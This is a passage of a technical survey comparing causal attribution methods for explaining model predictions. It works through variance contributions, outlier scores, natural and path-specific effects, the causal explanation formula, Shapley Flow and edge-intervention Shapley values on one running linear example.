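They also require every variable to increase with its own noise term when its causes are held fixed. This rules out XOR, because N_Y raises Y when X is 0 and lowers it when X is 1, and it rules out the altered running example for the same reason. For continuous variables, the noise value becomes a measure of how high the variable is compared with other cases whose causes have the same values. The restriction selects one set of equations for each graph and dataset. This is sensible for a train's delay, since a worse day means a later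 train whatever delay the train inherits, but it selects the wrong mechanism for an encrypted message.

Saha and colleagues state that, for both versions, a feature gets an ICC of zero if no intervention on it ever changes the distribution of the output. That holds for cause-first orders. When ICC is averaged over all orders, the same XOR equation is a counterexample because X gets ½ bit, although their restriction on the equations excludes this case.

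### From uncertainty to one observed value

Variance describes how f varies over all cases, so it doesn't explain why f = 7 in this one. For that, we can apply the same idea to the actual noise values, N1 = 1 and N2 = 2. The prediction is 3·1 + 2·2, so X1 contributes 3 and X2 contributes 4, which are also their asymmetric Shapley values from before. X1 is the larger source of variation in general, but X2 contributed more this time because N2 was two standard deviations above its mean. A railway planner who wants to reduce delays over the year needs the contributions to variance, while a passenger who asks why today's train was late needs the contributions for that case.

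Engineers often ask the second question about unusual values, for example when a website suddenly becomes slow. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, show why it's a mistake to blame the most extreme value. Their example uses the running example's equation for X2, with X1 = 2 and N2 = 1, so X2 = 3. X1 is 2 standard deviations from its mean and X2 is about 2.1 from its mean, so X2 is the stronger outlier. But the unusual event was at X1. Given X1, X2 behaved quite normally, since a noise value of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time.

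Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, develop this into a measure for single cases. Their outlier score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. They then replace the observed noise values with random ones, a few at a time, and record how the probability changes. For f = 7, counting only high values as extreme:

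- With both noise values as observed, f is certain to reach 7, so the score is 0.
- With N1 random and N2 = 2, f reaches 7 if N1 is at least 1. The probability is 0.159 and the score 1.841.
- With N2 random and N1 = 1, f reaches 7 if N2 is at least 2. The probability is 0.023 and the score 3.783.
- With both random, the probability is 0.026 and the score 3.646.

The Shapley formula gives X1 ½(1.841 − 0) + ½(3.646 − 3.783) = 0.852, and the remaining 2.794 goes to X2. Three questions about the same equations thus have three answers:

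| What is divided | Total | X1 | X2 | Percentage for X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of f | 13 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Value of f in this case | 7 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Outlier score of this case | 3.646 | 0.852 | 2.794 | 23% |

X1 does so badly in the last row because its larger coefficient barely affects the score. Budhathoki and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, for a target that is α times one standard normal noise term plus another. If both terms have the same value, their contributions are equal and don't depend on α. (The printed derivation loses a factor, which makes the contributions unequal for most noise values.) This happens because the event to explain is a value at least as high as the observed one, and even a small drop in a minor noise term is enough to bring the target below that. Counting slightly lower values as the same event would favour the term with the larger coefficient,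 but they decided against adding another parameter. They expect the problem to fade quickly as the number of variables grows.

Their simulations used 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations and placed one to five extreme noise values in each test case. The method ranked the true sources better than a ranking by each variable's distance from its mean. It did no worse than that ranking even after they removed 40% of the arrows from the assumed graph, though they warn against generalizing from this. They treated the ranking by coefficient as correct in these tests, but their appendix shows that it can conflict with the measure being tested.

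They also studied river flows in England, at a station just below the point where three rivers meet. Hidden common causes such as rainfall would have biased equations fitted to the data, so they instead assumed that all the water measured upstream reaches the station, and treated the rest of the station's flow as its noise. The method attributed the extreme flows on four days in March 2019 mainly to peaks at the upstream stations. This agrees with the raw measurements, but it is an easy test because high flows upstream are expected to cause high flows downstream.

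A noise value is informative only to the extent that the equation used to compute it is right. In the running example, X1 = 1 and X2 = 3 imply N2 = 2 if the equation held that day, but the same numbers would arise if N2 was 0 and the strength of the arrow had temporarily risen from 1 to 3. Budhathoki and colleagues interpret an unlikely noise value as either an unusual input or a broken mechanism, and in both cases their method points to X2. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) objects that this leaves out faults in the connections between variables, and also treats changes in the connections' weights as possible root causes. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a changed mechanism from a faulty measurement, such as a sensor that reports 3 when X2 is really 1. The distinction matters for repairs because replacing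 the sensor would not fix a broken mechanism.

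## Following an effect along arrows and paths

Intrinsic contributions separate what a variable adds from what it inherits, but they don't show which route its influence takes to the target. Mediation analysis assigns credit to the routes, such as the direct arrow from X1 to f and the path through X2.

Psychologists and epidemiologists routinely use mediation analysis. In *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, Shpitser (2012) cites a count that found at least one mediation test in about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals. One of his examples is a set of genetic variants that increase both smoking and the risk of lung cancer. The variants might make people more susceptible to the disease or only make them smoke more.

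Two classical methods calculate the indirect effect from regression coefficients. The product method multiplies the coefficient of X1 in the equation for X2 by the coefficient of X2 in the equation for f, which gives 1·2 = 2. The difference method takes the coefficient of X1 when X2 is left out of the regression and subtracts its coefficient when X2 is included, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The direct effect is 1, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 3. Shpitser warns that the two methods can disagree when the outcome is binary or the variables interact, and that there is evidence that neither method gives a satisfactory measure in those cases. A general definition of the indirect effect therefore can't rely on coefficients.

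### Natural direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines both kinds of effect with counterfactuals. In one example, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. One way to isolate the drug's direct effect is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those who take the drug with those who don't. The difference is the controlled direct effect, which helps a doctor decide whether to encourage aspirin during treatment.

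The manufacturer has a different question. If it could remove the side effect, would the drug still work? Patients would then take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, and this amount varies from person to person because people also get headaches for other reasons. To answer the question, we have to keep each patient's aspirin at that patient's own untreated level. For a cause X that changes from x* to x, a mediator Z and an outcome Y, the definitions are:

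natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]  
natural indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

Z(x*) is the value the mediator would have if X were x*. Y(x, Z(x*)) is a nested counterfactual, the outcome if X were x but the mediator had the value it would have had under x*. Nobody can observe this outcome in a single patient, who would have to be treated and untreated at once, so estimating it from data requires additional assumptions.

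The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed can't disable the arrow from X to Y. The natural version instead leaves X at its old value and changes only the mediator. Pearl gives examples of policies that isolate direct or indirect effects. If a law forbids employers to ask about gender and they can't learn it any other way, any remaining hiring disparity is the indirect effect of gender through qualifications. A firm that hides a decision from its competitor gets only the decision's direct effect, while a firm that tricks the competitor into expecting a decision it never carries out gets only the indirect effect.

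For the observed case in the running example, N2 = 2. With X1 = 0, X2 would be 2 and f would be 4. If X1 rises to 1 while X2 stays at 2, f is 5, so the natural direct effect is 1. If X1 stays at 0 in the function while X2 rises to 3, f is 6, so the natural indirect effect is 2. If both change, f is 7, so the total effect is 3, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

### When the parts do not add up

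The sum works because the model is linear. Suppose the function also contains the product of the two features, so that f = X1 + 2·X2 + X1·X2, and N2 is still 2. We can then combine either value of X1 in the function with either value of X2:

| | X2 = 2, as if X1 were 0 | X2 = 3, as if X1 were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 in the function | 4 | 6 |
| X1 = 1 in the function | 7 | 10 |

The total effect is 10 − 4 = 6. The direct effect is 7 − 4 = 3 and the indirect effect is 6 − 4 = 2, which leaves a remainder of 1. This remainder is the increase in X1 multiplied by the increase in X2. Neither natural effect includes it, because it occurs only if both features change and each natural effect is calculated by changing only one.

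The remainder can be the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the drug cures the patient.

One remedy is to subtract the reverse indirect effect from the direct effect. Starting from X1 = 1 and X2 = 3, we leave X1 at 1 in the function and move X2 back to 2, which changes f by 7 − 10 = −3. The subtraction gives 3 − (−3) = 6. The result always equals the total effect, because both effects contain the 7 and it cancels. But this gives the whole remainder to the indirect route, which now has 3 instead of 2. We could equally well subtract the reverse direct effect from the indirect effect, 2 − (−4)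 = 6, which gives the remainder to the direct route. For Pearl's patient, the first version credits the cure entirely to the aspirin and the second entirely to the drug.

Another remedy is to treat the two routes as players and average over both orders, as the Shapley formula does. The direct route adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it gets 3.5. The indirect route adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets 2.5. Each route receives half of the remainder. This treats the routes equally, but 3.5 is not the effect of any particular policy. A manufacturer that removes the side effect needs to know the effect of the direct route alone, which is 3.

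A third answer is to report the interaction as a separate term, so that the total is 3 + 2 + 1. We can go further, because the direct effect of 3 also contains some interaction. The controlled direct effect is 1 if we hold X2 at 0, 3 if we hold it at 2, and 4 if we hold it at 3. The total of 6 therefore has four parts:

- 1 from the coefficient of X1;
- 2 from the product of the change in X1 and the value that X2 would have had anyway;
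- 1 from the product of the change in X1 and the change in X2;
- 2 from the coefficient of X2.

This list is complete, but it doesn't determine how much credit each route deserves. It also gets long, since m routes can produce 2^m − 1 terms, one for each non-empty combination of routes.

The choice between these answers matters only if the total has to be divided. Someone deciding whether to shut off one route needs to know the effect of shutting it off, and the remainder then reflects how the two routes work together.

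### Effects along chosen paths

With more than one mediator, the distinction between direct and indirect effects is too coarse for some questions. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. AZT affects survival directly, but in their model it also causes pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly may want to know how patients on AZT would fare if their use of antibiotics affected survival as it would have without AZT. Neither the direct effect of AZT nor its indirect effect through all the other variables answers that question.

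A path-specific effect answers such questions. The definition has four steps:

1. Choose which arrows in the graph stay open. The others are blocked.
2. Compute every variable with the cause at its old value.
3. Set the cause to its new value and compute every variable again. A variable receives the new value of a direct cause through an open arrow, and the old value from step 2 through a blocked one.
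4. Subtract the old outcome from the new outcome.

Opening only the arrow from AZT to survival gives the natural direct effect, and blocking only that arrow gives the natural indirect effect. To answer the question about antibiotics, we block the arrow from antibiotics to survival and compare the result with the total effect.

Pneumonia must then have its new value when it affects survival directly and, at the same time, its old value when it determines the antibiotics. Because of this conflict, we can't in general determine the effect, even with data from experiments. The conflict doesn't arise for painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through them. Blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival therefore has the same result as blocking the arrow from AZT to headaches.

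Like the two natural effects, path-specific effects may not add up to the total effect, because each is measured with the other paths held at their old values. The number of paths also grows quickly with the number of mediators. If ten mediators come in a fixed order and each variable affects all the later ones, there are 1,024 paths from the cause to the outcome but only 66 arrows.

### Separating effects from confounding

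Courts and regulators usually begin with a difference between two groups, but part of that difference may not be an effect of group membership. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) imagine that an applicant sues a company for religious discrimination. The company hires only highly educated people and considers neither applicants' religion nor where they live. It still hires believers less often, because education makes people less religious in this example. The disparity exists because education affects both religion and hiring, while religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring.

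To account for such a difference, Zhang and Bareinboim derive what they call the causal explanation formula. It moves from the average outcome of one group, with X = x₀, to the average outcome of another, with X = x₁, in three steps:

1. We replace the people in the first group with the people in the second but set their X to x₀. Any change in the average must come from what preceded X. This is the spurious effect.
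2. We let the mediators respond to x₁, while X still enters the outcome directly as x₀. This is the indirect effect for the second group.
3. We let X enter the outcome directly as x₁. The change is minus the direct effect of going back from x₁ to x₀.

The formula adds the three changes:

observed difference = spurious effect + indirect effect − reverse direct effect

This formula uses the same subtraction as before and adds a term for confounding. It holds for any equations because each step starts where the previous one ended. In linear models, the reverse direct effect is the direct effect with the opposite sign, so the formula becomes the sum of the three effects.

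In the running example without the product term, X1 is a common cause of X2 and f. As we saw earlier, the expected f is 2.5 among cases with X2 = 1 and 7.5 among cases with X2 = 3. The second group has an average X1 of 1.5, so setting its X2 to 1 would give an expected f of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The spurious effect is therefore 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. The indirect effect is 0 because no mediator lies between X2 and f. Setting X2 back to 3 adds a direct effect of 4, which brings the total difference between the groups to 5. Conditional Shapley values include the confounding in the features' shares, whereas the explanation formula lists it separately.

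Zhang and Bareinboim tested the formula on 5,000 simulated applicants in the religion example. The disparity in hiring was −1, the largest possible. The spurious effect was also −1, and the direct and indirect effects were 0, so the company's defence correctly described how it makes decisions. The formula doesn't determine whether the company may legally use education in this way.

In another simulation, with hidden common causes, the groups had nearly the same outcomes and the total effect was about −0.01. The direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect was about −0.80. These add up to −1.61, so the remainder must be about 1.60 to give the total effect. A change along either the direct or the indirect path alone makes the outcome much less likely, but the two changes together cancel out, as they can under XOR. A regulator who looked only at the difference between the groups would see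 no reason to investigate.

The formula is less reliable for predicting the result of a reform. In a third simulation, the disparity of 0.352 consisted of a spurious part of 0.231, a direct part of 0.075 and an indirect part of 0.046. (The paper swaps the spurious and indirect numbers in one place, but its later calculations require the values given here.) To predict the disparity that would remain after a reform, Zhang and Bareinboim drop the term for the mechanism that the reform disables. They conclude that removing the spurious part would be best because it would leave a disparity of only 0.121.

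When mechanisms interact, dropping a term can give the wrong answer. In the version of the running example with the product X1·X2, taking the indirect step first gives an indirect part of 2 and a direct part of 4. Suppose a reform stops X2 from responding to X1. Dropping the indirect part gives a predicted effect of 4, which is correct if the reform holds X2 at 3. If X2 stays at its old value of 2, the remaining effect is 3. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing the value at which the reform fixes X2, as well as which route it disables.

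### Shapley Flow

The methods so far follow a change in one variable, but explaining a whole prediction requires changing several variables from ordinary values to those of the case. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, divide the resulting change in the prediction among the arrows of the causal graph. They argue that any method that credits only features leaves something out. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement, but its function uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal values give the season no credit, while asymmetric values give it all the credit, even though switching off the sprinkler would change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit among the features, so a feature can lose some of its share merely because variables it affects are also in the list.

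Wang and colleagues imagine a line across the graph, with the sources on one side and the prediction on the other. Everything beyond the line counts as the model, and the arrows that cross the line are its inputs. They then state four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits of the arrows that cross any such line add up to the difference between the prediction for the case and the prediction for a reference case.
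- Boundary consistency: an arrow gets the same credit for every line it crosses.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the credits for each model.
- Dummy: an arrow that never changes the prediction gets zero.

Shapley Flow is the only measure that satisfies all four when the arrows can act only in orders that are consistent with every line. The procedure is:

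1. Give every variable its reference value.
2. Start at a source and follow arrows to the prediction, updating each variable on the way.
3. Credit the change in the prediction to every arrow on this path.
4. Go back to the last variable that still has an unused outgoing arrow and follow that arrow to the prediction. Continue until every path has had its turn.
5. Repeat for all the orders in which one could choose the arrows, and average the credits.

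Each update must reach the prediction before the next one starts. For example, if a line makes X2 part of the model, any change that arrives at X2 affects the output immediately. If another update came before X2 passed on its change, the order would make sense for some lines but not others, and the same arrow could get different credits depending on the line.

For the original running example, we include the noise terms as sources and start from their means of 0. The path from N1 through X1 directly to f adds 1. The path from N1 through X1 and X2 adds 2, and the path from N2 through X2 adds 4. The arrow from X2 to f lies on the last two paths, so it gets 6. There are three ways to draw the line:

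| Position of the line | Credits of the arrows that cross it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| After the noise terms | N1→X1: 3, N2→X2: 4 | 7 |
| After X1 | X1→f: 1, X1→X2: 2, N2→X2: 4 | 7 |
| Just before f | X1→f: 1, X2→f: 6 | 7 |

The last arrows give the marginal shares of 1 and 6, and the first arrows give the asymmetric shares of 3 and 4. Seen this way, the two measures differ only in which part of the graph counts as the model. The symmetric causal shares of 2 and 5 don't correspond to any line.

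The axioms imply that flow is conserved, so the credit entering a feature equals the credit leaving it. X1 receives 3 and passes on 1 + 2, while X2 receives 2 + 4 and passes on 6. If we put an exact copy K after X1, as we did for intrinsic contributions, flow is still conserved. The arrow from X1 to K carries 3, and K passes on the same 1 and 2. The other credits stay the same, and the graph shows that the signal went through K.

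But conservation also means that we can't add up the credits of all the features. X1 passes on 3 and X2 passes on 6, which adds up to 9 instead of 7 because both numbers include the 2 that travels from X1 through X2. To get one number per feature that sums to 7, we have to choose a line, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one line over another.

The matches with the older measures are also less general than the linear example suggests. When the function includes the product X1·X2, the average prediction is 1 and the total to explain is 9. The first arrows carry 4 and 5, whereas the asymmetric shares are 3 and 6. Wang and colleagues state that the sources get the same credit as under asymmetric values, but this holds only if both methods treat the noise terms as players. Shapley Flow averages over both orders of N1 and N2, while asymmetric values for the features always put X1 first.

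An interaction also complicates the claim that the credits show what would happen if a causal link broke. If only X1 changes from 0 to 1 and N2 stays at 2, Shapley Flow gives the arrow from X1 to X2 a credit of 2.5, the averaged indirect effect calculated earlier. Breaking that arrow while X1 is 1 would lower the prediction from 10 to 7, a drop of 3 rather than 2.5.

Wang and colleagues first tested their method, Shapley Flow, on linear models, using random graphs with ten nodes and data on 9,932 people from a US nutrition survey. They compared each method's credits with the true direct effect of each feature and with the full change in output after an intervention on it. Shapley Flow had no error on either. Marginal values had no error on direct effects but an average error of about 1 on the full change, while conditional and asymmetric values had errors on both. This checks that Shapley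 Flow works as intended, but the comparison is hardly fair to the other methods, which give one number per feature and so can't match two different targets.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the survey data to predict survival and explained its output for a person aged 40, using a person aged 35 as the reference. Marginal values gave age a credit of 0.10 towards higher mortality, and asymmetric values gave it 0.16 because age also acts through blood pressure. Conditional values gave it −0.26, as though being older protected people. The credit was negative because the person's low magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so adding the real age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow split age's influence into a direct part and a part that came through blood pressure. Wang and colleagues drew the causal graph from what they call their limited understanding of the subject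 and describe it as an oversimplification, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't establish anything about mortality.

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, developed a related method, the recursive Shapley value, which is also the only measure that satisfies its own set of flow axioms. According to Sun and colleagues, it first divides the total among the source variables and then passes each source's credit down the graph. Singal and colleagues illustrate the problem on their slides with two sources that both change from 0 to 1:

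X3 = 5·X1, X4 = X2, X5 = X2  
Y = X1 + X3 + 2·X4 + 2·X5

Y rises from 0 to 10. Multiplying the coefficients along each path shows that X1 contributes 1 directly and 5 through X3, while X2 contributes 2 through X4 and 2 through X5. Crediting only the sources would give X1 6 and X2 4, which hides that half of the effect depends on the link from X1 to X3. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, continue this work on how changes in the sources spread through a graph, and compare it with direct and indirect effects.

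### Intervening on arrows

Getting a single share for each feature requires converting the arrows' credits back into credits for features without counting anything twice. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAG-SHAP. Its players are the arrows between features and from features to the prediction. Intervening on an arrow makes it transmit the value from the case being explained, while all other arrows from the same feature continue to transmit whatever value that feature has.

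In the running example, the arrows are X1→X2, X1→f and X2→f. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it, so X1→X2 comes before X2→f, while X1→f can come anywhere. This leaves three possible orders. An arrow's credit is the average amount it adds across these orders, and a feature's share is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

When X1→X2 transmits 1, the mean of X2 rises from 0 to 1 and the expected prediction rises by 2. Fixing X1→f adds 1. When X2→f transmits 3, the mean of X2 has already risen by 1 because of X1, so this arrow adds only the 4 that comes from N2. The shares are 3 for X1 and 4 for X2, which add up to 7. The last arrow carried 6 in Shapley Flow because its total there includes the 2 it passes on from X1.

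These are the asymmetric shares again. The two methods separate when features interact, as they do with the product X1·X2 in the function:

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 3 | 6 |
| Symmetric causal | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Edge intervention | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| First arrows of Shapley Flow | 4 | 5 |

X1 gets more than its asymmetric share because its arrow to f sometimes comes after the arrow from X2, so that it gains credit from their joint effect. This is the improvement that Sun and colleagues wanted. They define four properties and argue that only their method has them all:

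- Causality: shares depend on interventions and not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the features' shares add up to the total.
- Externality: a feature can gain credit from cooperating with the features it affects.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence and not for what it inherits.

They judge that marginal, conditional and symmetric causal values lack causality, and that asymmetric values lack externality. They also judge that Shapley Flow lacks efficiency and exogeneity, and that the recursive Shapley value lacks efficiency, exogeneity and externality.

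Some of these criticisms are weaker than they look. Shapley Flow lacks efficiency only if we add up the outgoing credits of all features, which gives the 9 from above. Shapley Flow doesn't claim that this sum equals the total, and the credits do add up to the total across every line. The criticism about exogeneity rests on the assumption that only features without causes can contribute something of their own. That is true in a graph without noise terms, but Wang and colleagues gave every feature a noise node in their survey experiment. In the running example, such a node gives X2 its own credit of 4. A fairer criticism is that using noise nodes requires knowing the noise values, whereas the edge method needs only the graph and the distribution of the features.

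The assessment also lists exogeneity as a property of marginal values, although the marginal share of X2 in the running example is 6, which includes the 2 it inherited. Because the properties are stated in words, readers can disagree about which methods have them.

Their example with the larger of two numbers also favours the method less than it seems to. They report shares of 1½ for X1 and ½ for X2, but they measure these from a prediction of 0, as they do the symmetric shares they criticize. If the shares are measured from the average prediction of 1, the edge method gives each feature ½, as asymmetric values do.

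The objection about a link of zero strength also applies to this method. In the XOR case where the function returns 1, two independent features share a total of ½, and each gets ¼ if there is no arrow between them. If we add an arrow from X1 to X2 that has no effect, it must still come before X2→f in the ordering. X2→f then comes last in two of the three possible orders and receives the whole joint effect, so the shares change to ⅙ for X1 and ⅓ for X2. Asymmetric values change the shares more, to 0 and ½, for the same reason. Shapley Flow with noise nodes gives each feature ¼ with or without the added arrow.

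Sun and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, on census data about income and on data about the wages of young men. In the simulation, X1 and X2 are independent causes of both X3 and X4, and the target is X1·X3 + X2·X4. The benchmark came from a modified graph in which they split each root cause into copies, one for each of its outgoing arrows. They computed asymmetric causal Shapley values on this graph and added up the copies. The average distances from the benchmark, for neural networks trained on each dataset, were:

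| | Simulation | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge intervention | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The edge method was also closest to the benchmark for models built from decision trees, even after a correction for sampling error. The benchmark almost guarantees this result, because once every copy has a single outgoing arrow, setting a copy is the same as intervening on its arrow, and the benchmark is just the edge method computed in another way. The distances show that the algorithm approximates its own definition well and that the other measures differ from it, sometimes by a lot, but they don't show that the definition is the right one. Sun and colleagues also left out Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value, on the grounds that every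 feature in their data has an influence of its own, so the experiments never compare the edge method with the two other methods that assign credit to arrows.

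## How contribution measures and path decompositions differ

The methods described so far give many different numbers for the same case, X1 = 1, X2 = 3 and f = 7. Most of the differences arise because the numbers answer different questions:

| Measure | Total | Parts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 7 | X1: 1, X2: 6 | How far does entering each value into the program move its output from the average? |
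| Conditional Shapley | 7 | X1: 1.25, X2: 5.75 | How far does learning each value move an observer's expected prediction? |
| Causal Shapley | 7 | X1: 2, X2: 5 | How far does setting each real feature move the expected prediction, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 7 | X1: 3, X2: 4 | How far does each feature move it once its causes have their values? |
| Actual noise values | 7 | X1: 3, X2: 4 | What did each variable add this time to what it inherited? |
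| Edge intervention | 7 | X1: 3, X2: 4 | How much do the arrows leaving each feature add? |
| ICC, variance | 13 | X1: 9, X2: 4 | How much of the variation in f over all cases starts at each variable? |
| Outlier score | 3.646 | X1: 0.852, X2: 2.794 | How far does each variable's noise explain why such a high f is rare? |
| Shapley Flow | 7 | X1→f: 1, X1→X2: 2, N2→X2: 4, X2→f: 6 | How much of the change from a reference case passes along each arrow? |
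| Natural effects, X1 from 0 to 1 | 3 | direct: 1, through X2: 2 | By which routes does this one change reach f? |
| Explanation formula, X2 = 1 against X2 = 3 | 5 | spurious: 1, indirect: 0, direct: 4 | Why do these two groups differ on average? |

In three rows, the contributions are 3 for X1 and 4 for X2. These rows agree only because the model is linear. If the function also contained the product X1·X2, their values would differ too.

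### Totals, units and contrasts

Most of the contribution measures divide up 7, the difference between this case and the average, while the natural effects divide up 3, the effect of raising X1 from 0 to 1. The other 4 comes from N2, which changing X1 does not affect, so the natural effects do not include it.

The choice of which total to divide matters most in ordinary cases. If X1 and X2 are both 0, f equals its average and all four kinds of Shapley value are zero for both features. But raising X1 from −1 to 0 still adds 3 to f, 1 directly and 2 through X2. Someone who gets an average result may want to know what caused it, and dividing the departure from the average doesn't show that.

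Contribution measures usually give one number to each variable, while mediation analysis takes one variable as the cause and gives a number to each path from it to the outcome. We can't convert one into the other by matching numbers. In the table, X1's causal Shapley value and natural indirect effect are both 2, but this is a coincidence, since the Shapley value is the direct effect of 1 plus half of the effect through X2. A company needs numbers for variables to compare sales calls with discounts, and numbers for paths to learn why calls work.

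Another difference is that a Shapley value compares a feature's value with a whole population, while a natural effect compares two named values. If we start from X1 = −1 instead of 0, the natural effects double to 2 and 4, while the Shapley values stay the same. If the mean of X1 in the population rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, both the marginal and the causal Shapley values of X1 = 1 fall to zero, because 1 is now the average. The natural effects of a change from 0 to 1 are still 1 and 2. This difference is partly a matter of convention, since Shapley Flow and the counterfactual Shapley values of Sharma and colleagues also use a named reference case.

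Causal Shapley values depend on what happens on average after an intervention, whereas natural effects are nested counterfactuals and can describe a single case. In a linear model, an effect has the same size on average as in a single case. When f includes the product X1·X2, raising X1 from 0 to 1 adds 4 to f on average but 6 in our case, because N2 = 2 makes X2 unusually high. Describing a single case in this way requires stronger assumptions.

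The measures differ in how they assign the 2 units of f that come from X1 through X2. Marginal Shapley values assign them to X2, causal Shapley values split them equally between the two features, and asymmetric Shapley values assign them to X1. Mediation analysis assigns them to the path from X1 through X2, without dividing them between the features.

Janzing and colleagues argue that it makes sense to have different notions of influence because they correspond to different interventions. In their example, a driver transports a bank's money. The driver could steal it, so an intervention on the driver's behaviour could greatly reduce the bank's revenue. But an economist listing the factors behind the revenue would include the driver only if such thefts happen with significant probability. Intrinsic contribution suits the economist because it counts only variation that occurs, whereas a security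 manager deciding how carefully to vet drivers has to consider what they could do.

### Why a Shapley value's direct part is not a natural direct effect

Heskes and colleagues split a causal Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. These parts have similar names to the natural direct and indirect effects in mediation analysis, but different values. For X1 in the running example, both parts are 1, while the natural direct and indirect effects of a change from 0 to 1 are 1 and 2.

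One reason is the averaging over orders. With f = 2·X2, X1 has an indirect part of 2 when it comes before X2 and 0 when it comes after, so its average indirect part is 1. The averaging also makes the result depend on how many intermediate variables the model includes. If we put an exact copy of X1 between X1 and X2, X1 has an indirect effect only when it comes before both the copy and X2, which happens in a third of the orders. Its indirect part falls to 0.67, although the natural indirect effect is 2 with or without the copy.

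The contrast is another reason, and it matters even if X1 always comes first. The direct part then compares f with X1 fixed at 1 and f with X1 varying as usual, while X2 keeps its ordinary distribution in both. Write x* for an old value of X1 and X2(x*) for the value X2 would have under it. If X1 and X2 have no hidden common cause, the direct part is the average of

f(1, X2(x*)) − f(x*, X2(x*))

over the usual values of x* and the noise in X2. It is thus an average of natural direct effects from many starting points. The indirect part is the average of f(1, X2(1)) − f(1, X2(x*)). Here X1 already has its new value in the function while X2 moves, so the indirect part also contains any interaction between the two routes, which a natural indirect effect leaves out.

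The function with the product X1·X2 shows how much this can matter. The natural direct effect of moving X1 from x* to 1, averaged over N2, is 1 − x*². Starting from 0, it is 1. Averaged over the usual values of X1, whose variance is 1, it is 0:

| | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley, X1 first | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Causal Shapley, X2 first | 4 | 0 | – | 4 |
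| Causal Shapley, average | 2 | 1.5 | – | 3.5 |
| Natural effects, population average | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Natural effects, this case | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

So the direct influence of X1 can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 under the same equations. All five values are calculated correctly, but a reader can't tell from the word "direct" alone which one is meant.

The Shapley parts and the natural effects agree if the model is linear, X1 always comes before the features it affects, and the old value of X1 is its mean. In the original running example, asymmetric causal Shapley values meet these conditions and split X1's contribution of 3 into 1 and 2. Symmetric causal values don't meet the ordering condition, so they understate the indirect effect even in the simplest linear chain.

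### Splitting an action's effect between agents and states

Triantafyllou and colleagues use contribution measures and path decompositions together in one decomposition. They study situations in which several agents act repeatedly, such as a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The patient's state depends on the previous state and the actions taken in it, and the agents choose their actions based on the current state. An early action can therefore affect the outcome through an enormous number of paths, many of which mean nothing to the people involved. They divide the effect into the part that passes through the agents' later actions and the part that passes through the patient's state, rather than measuring each path separately.

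In their example, a simulated treatment fails. At step 10, the AI recommended mechanical ventilation and the clinician accepted. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. To divide this effect, they infer the noise terms from what happened and compare three versions of the story:

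1. In the actual story, the treatment fails, so the outcome is 0.
2. In a mixed story, the action at step 10 stays as it was, but from then on both agents do what they would have done after the override. The expected outcome is about 0.374.
3. In the full counterfactual, the clinician overrides the AI, and both the patient and the agents respond. The expected outcome is 0.82.

Moving from the actual to the mixed story gives the total agent-specific effect. Moving back from the full counterfactual to the mixed story gives the reverse state-specific effect, which is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. The theorem states:

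total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the example, 0.374 of the 0.82 effect (about 45.6%) comes from how the clinician and the AI would have responded, and the other 0.446 (about 54.4%) comes from the influence on the patient's state.

The theorem extends Pearl's result for natural effects. It holds because of the same cancellation and has the same ambiguity about interactions. If the changed treatment works better in combination with the agents' later responses, that joint gain counts entirely toward the state part. The opposite subtraction would count it toward the agents' part and could produce different percentages.

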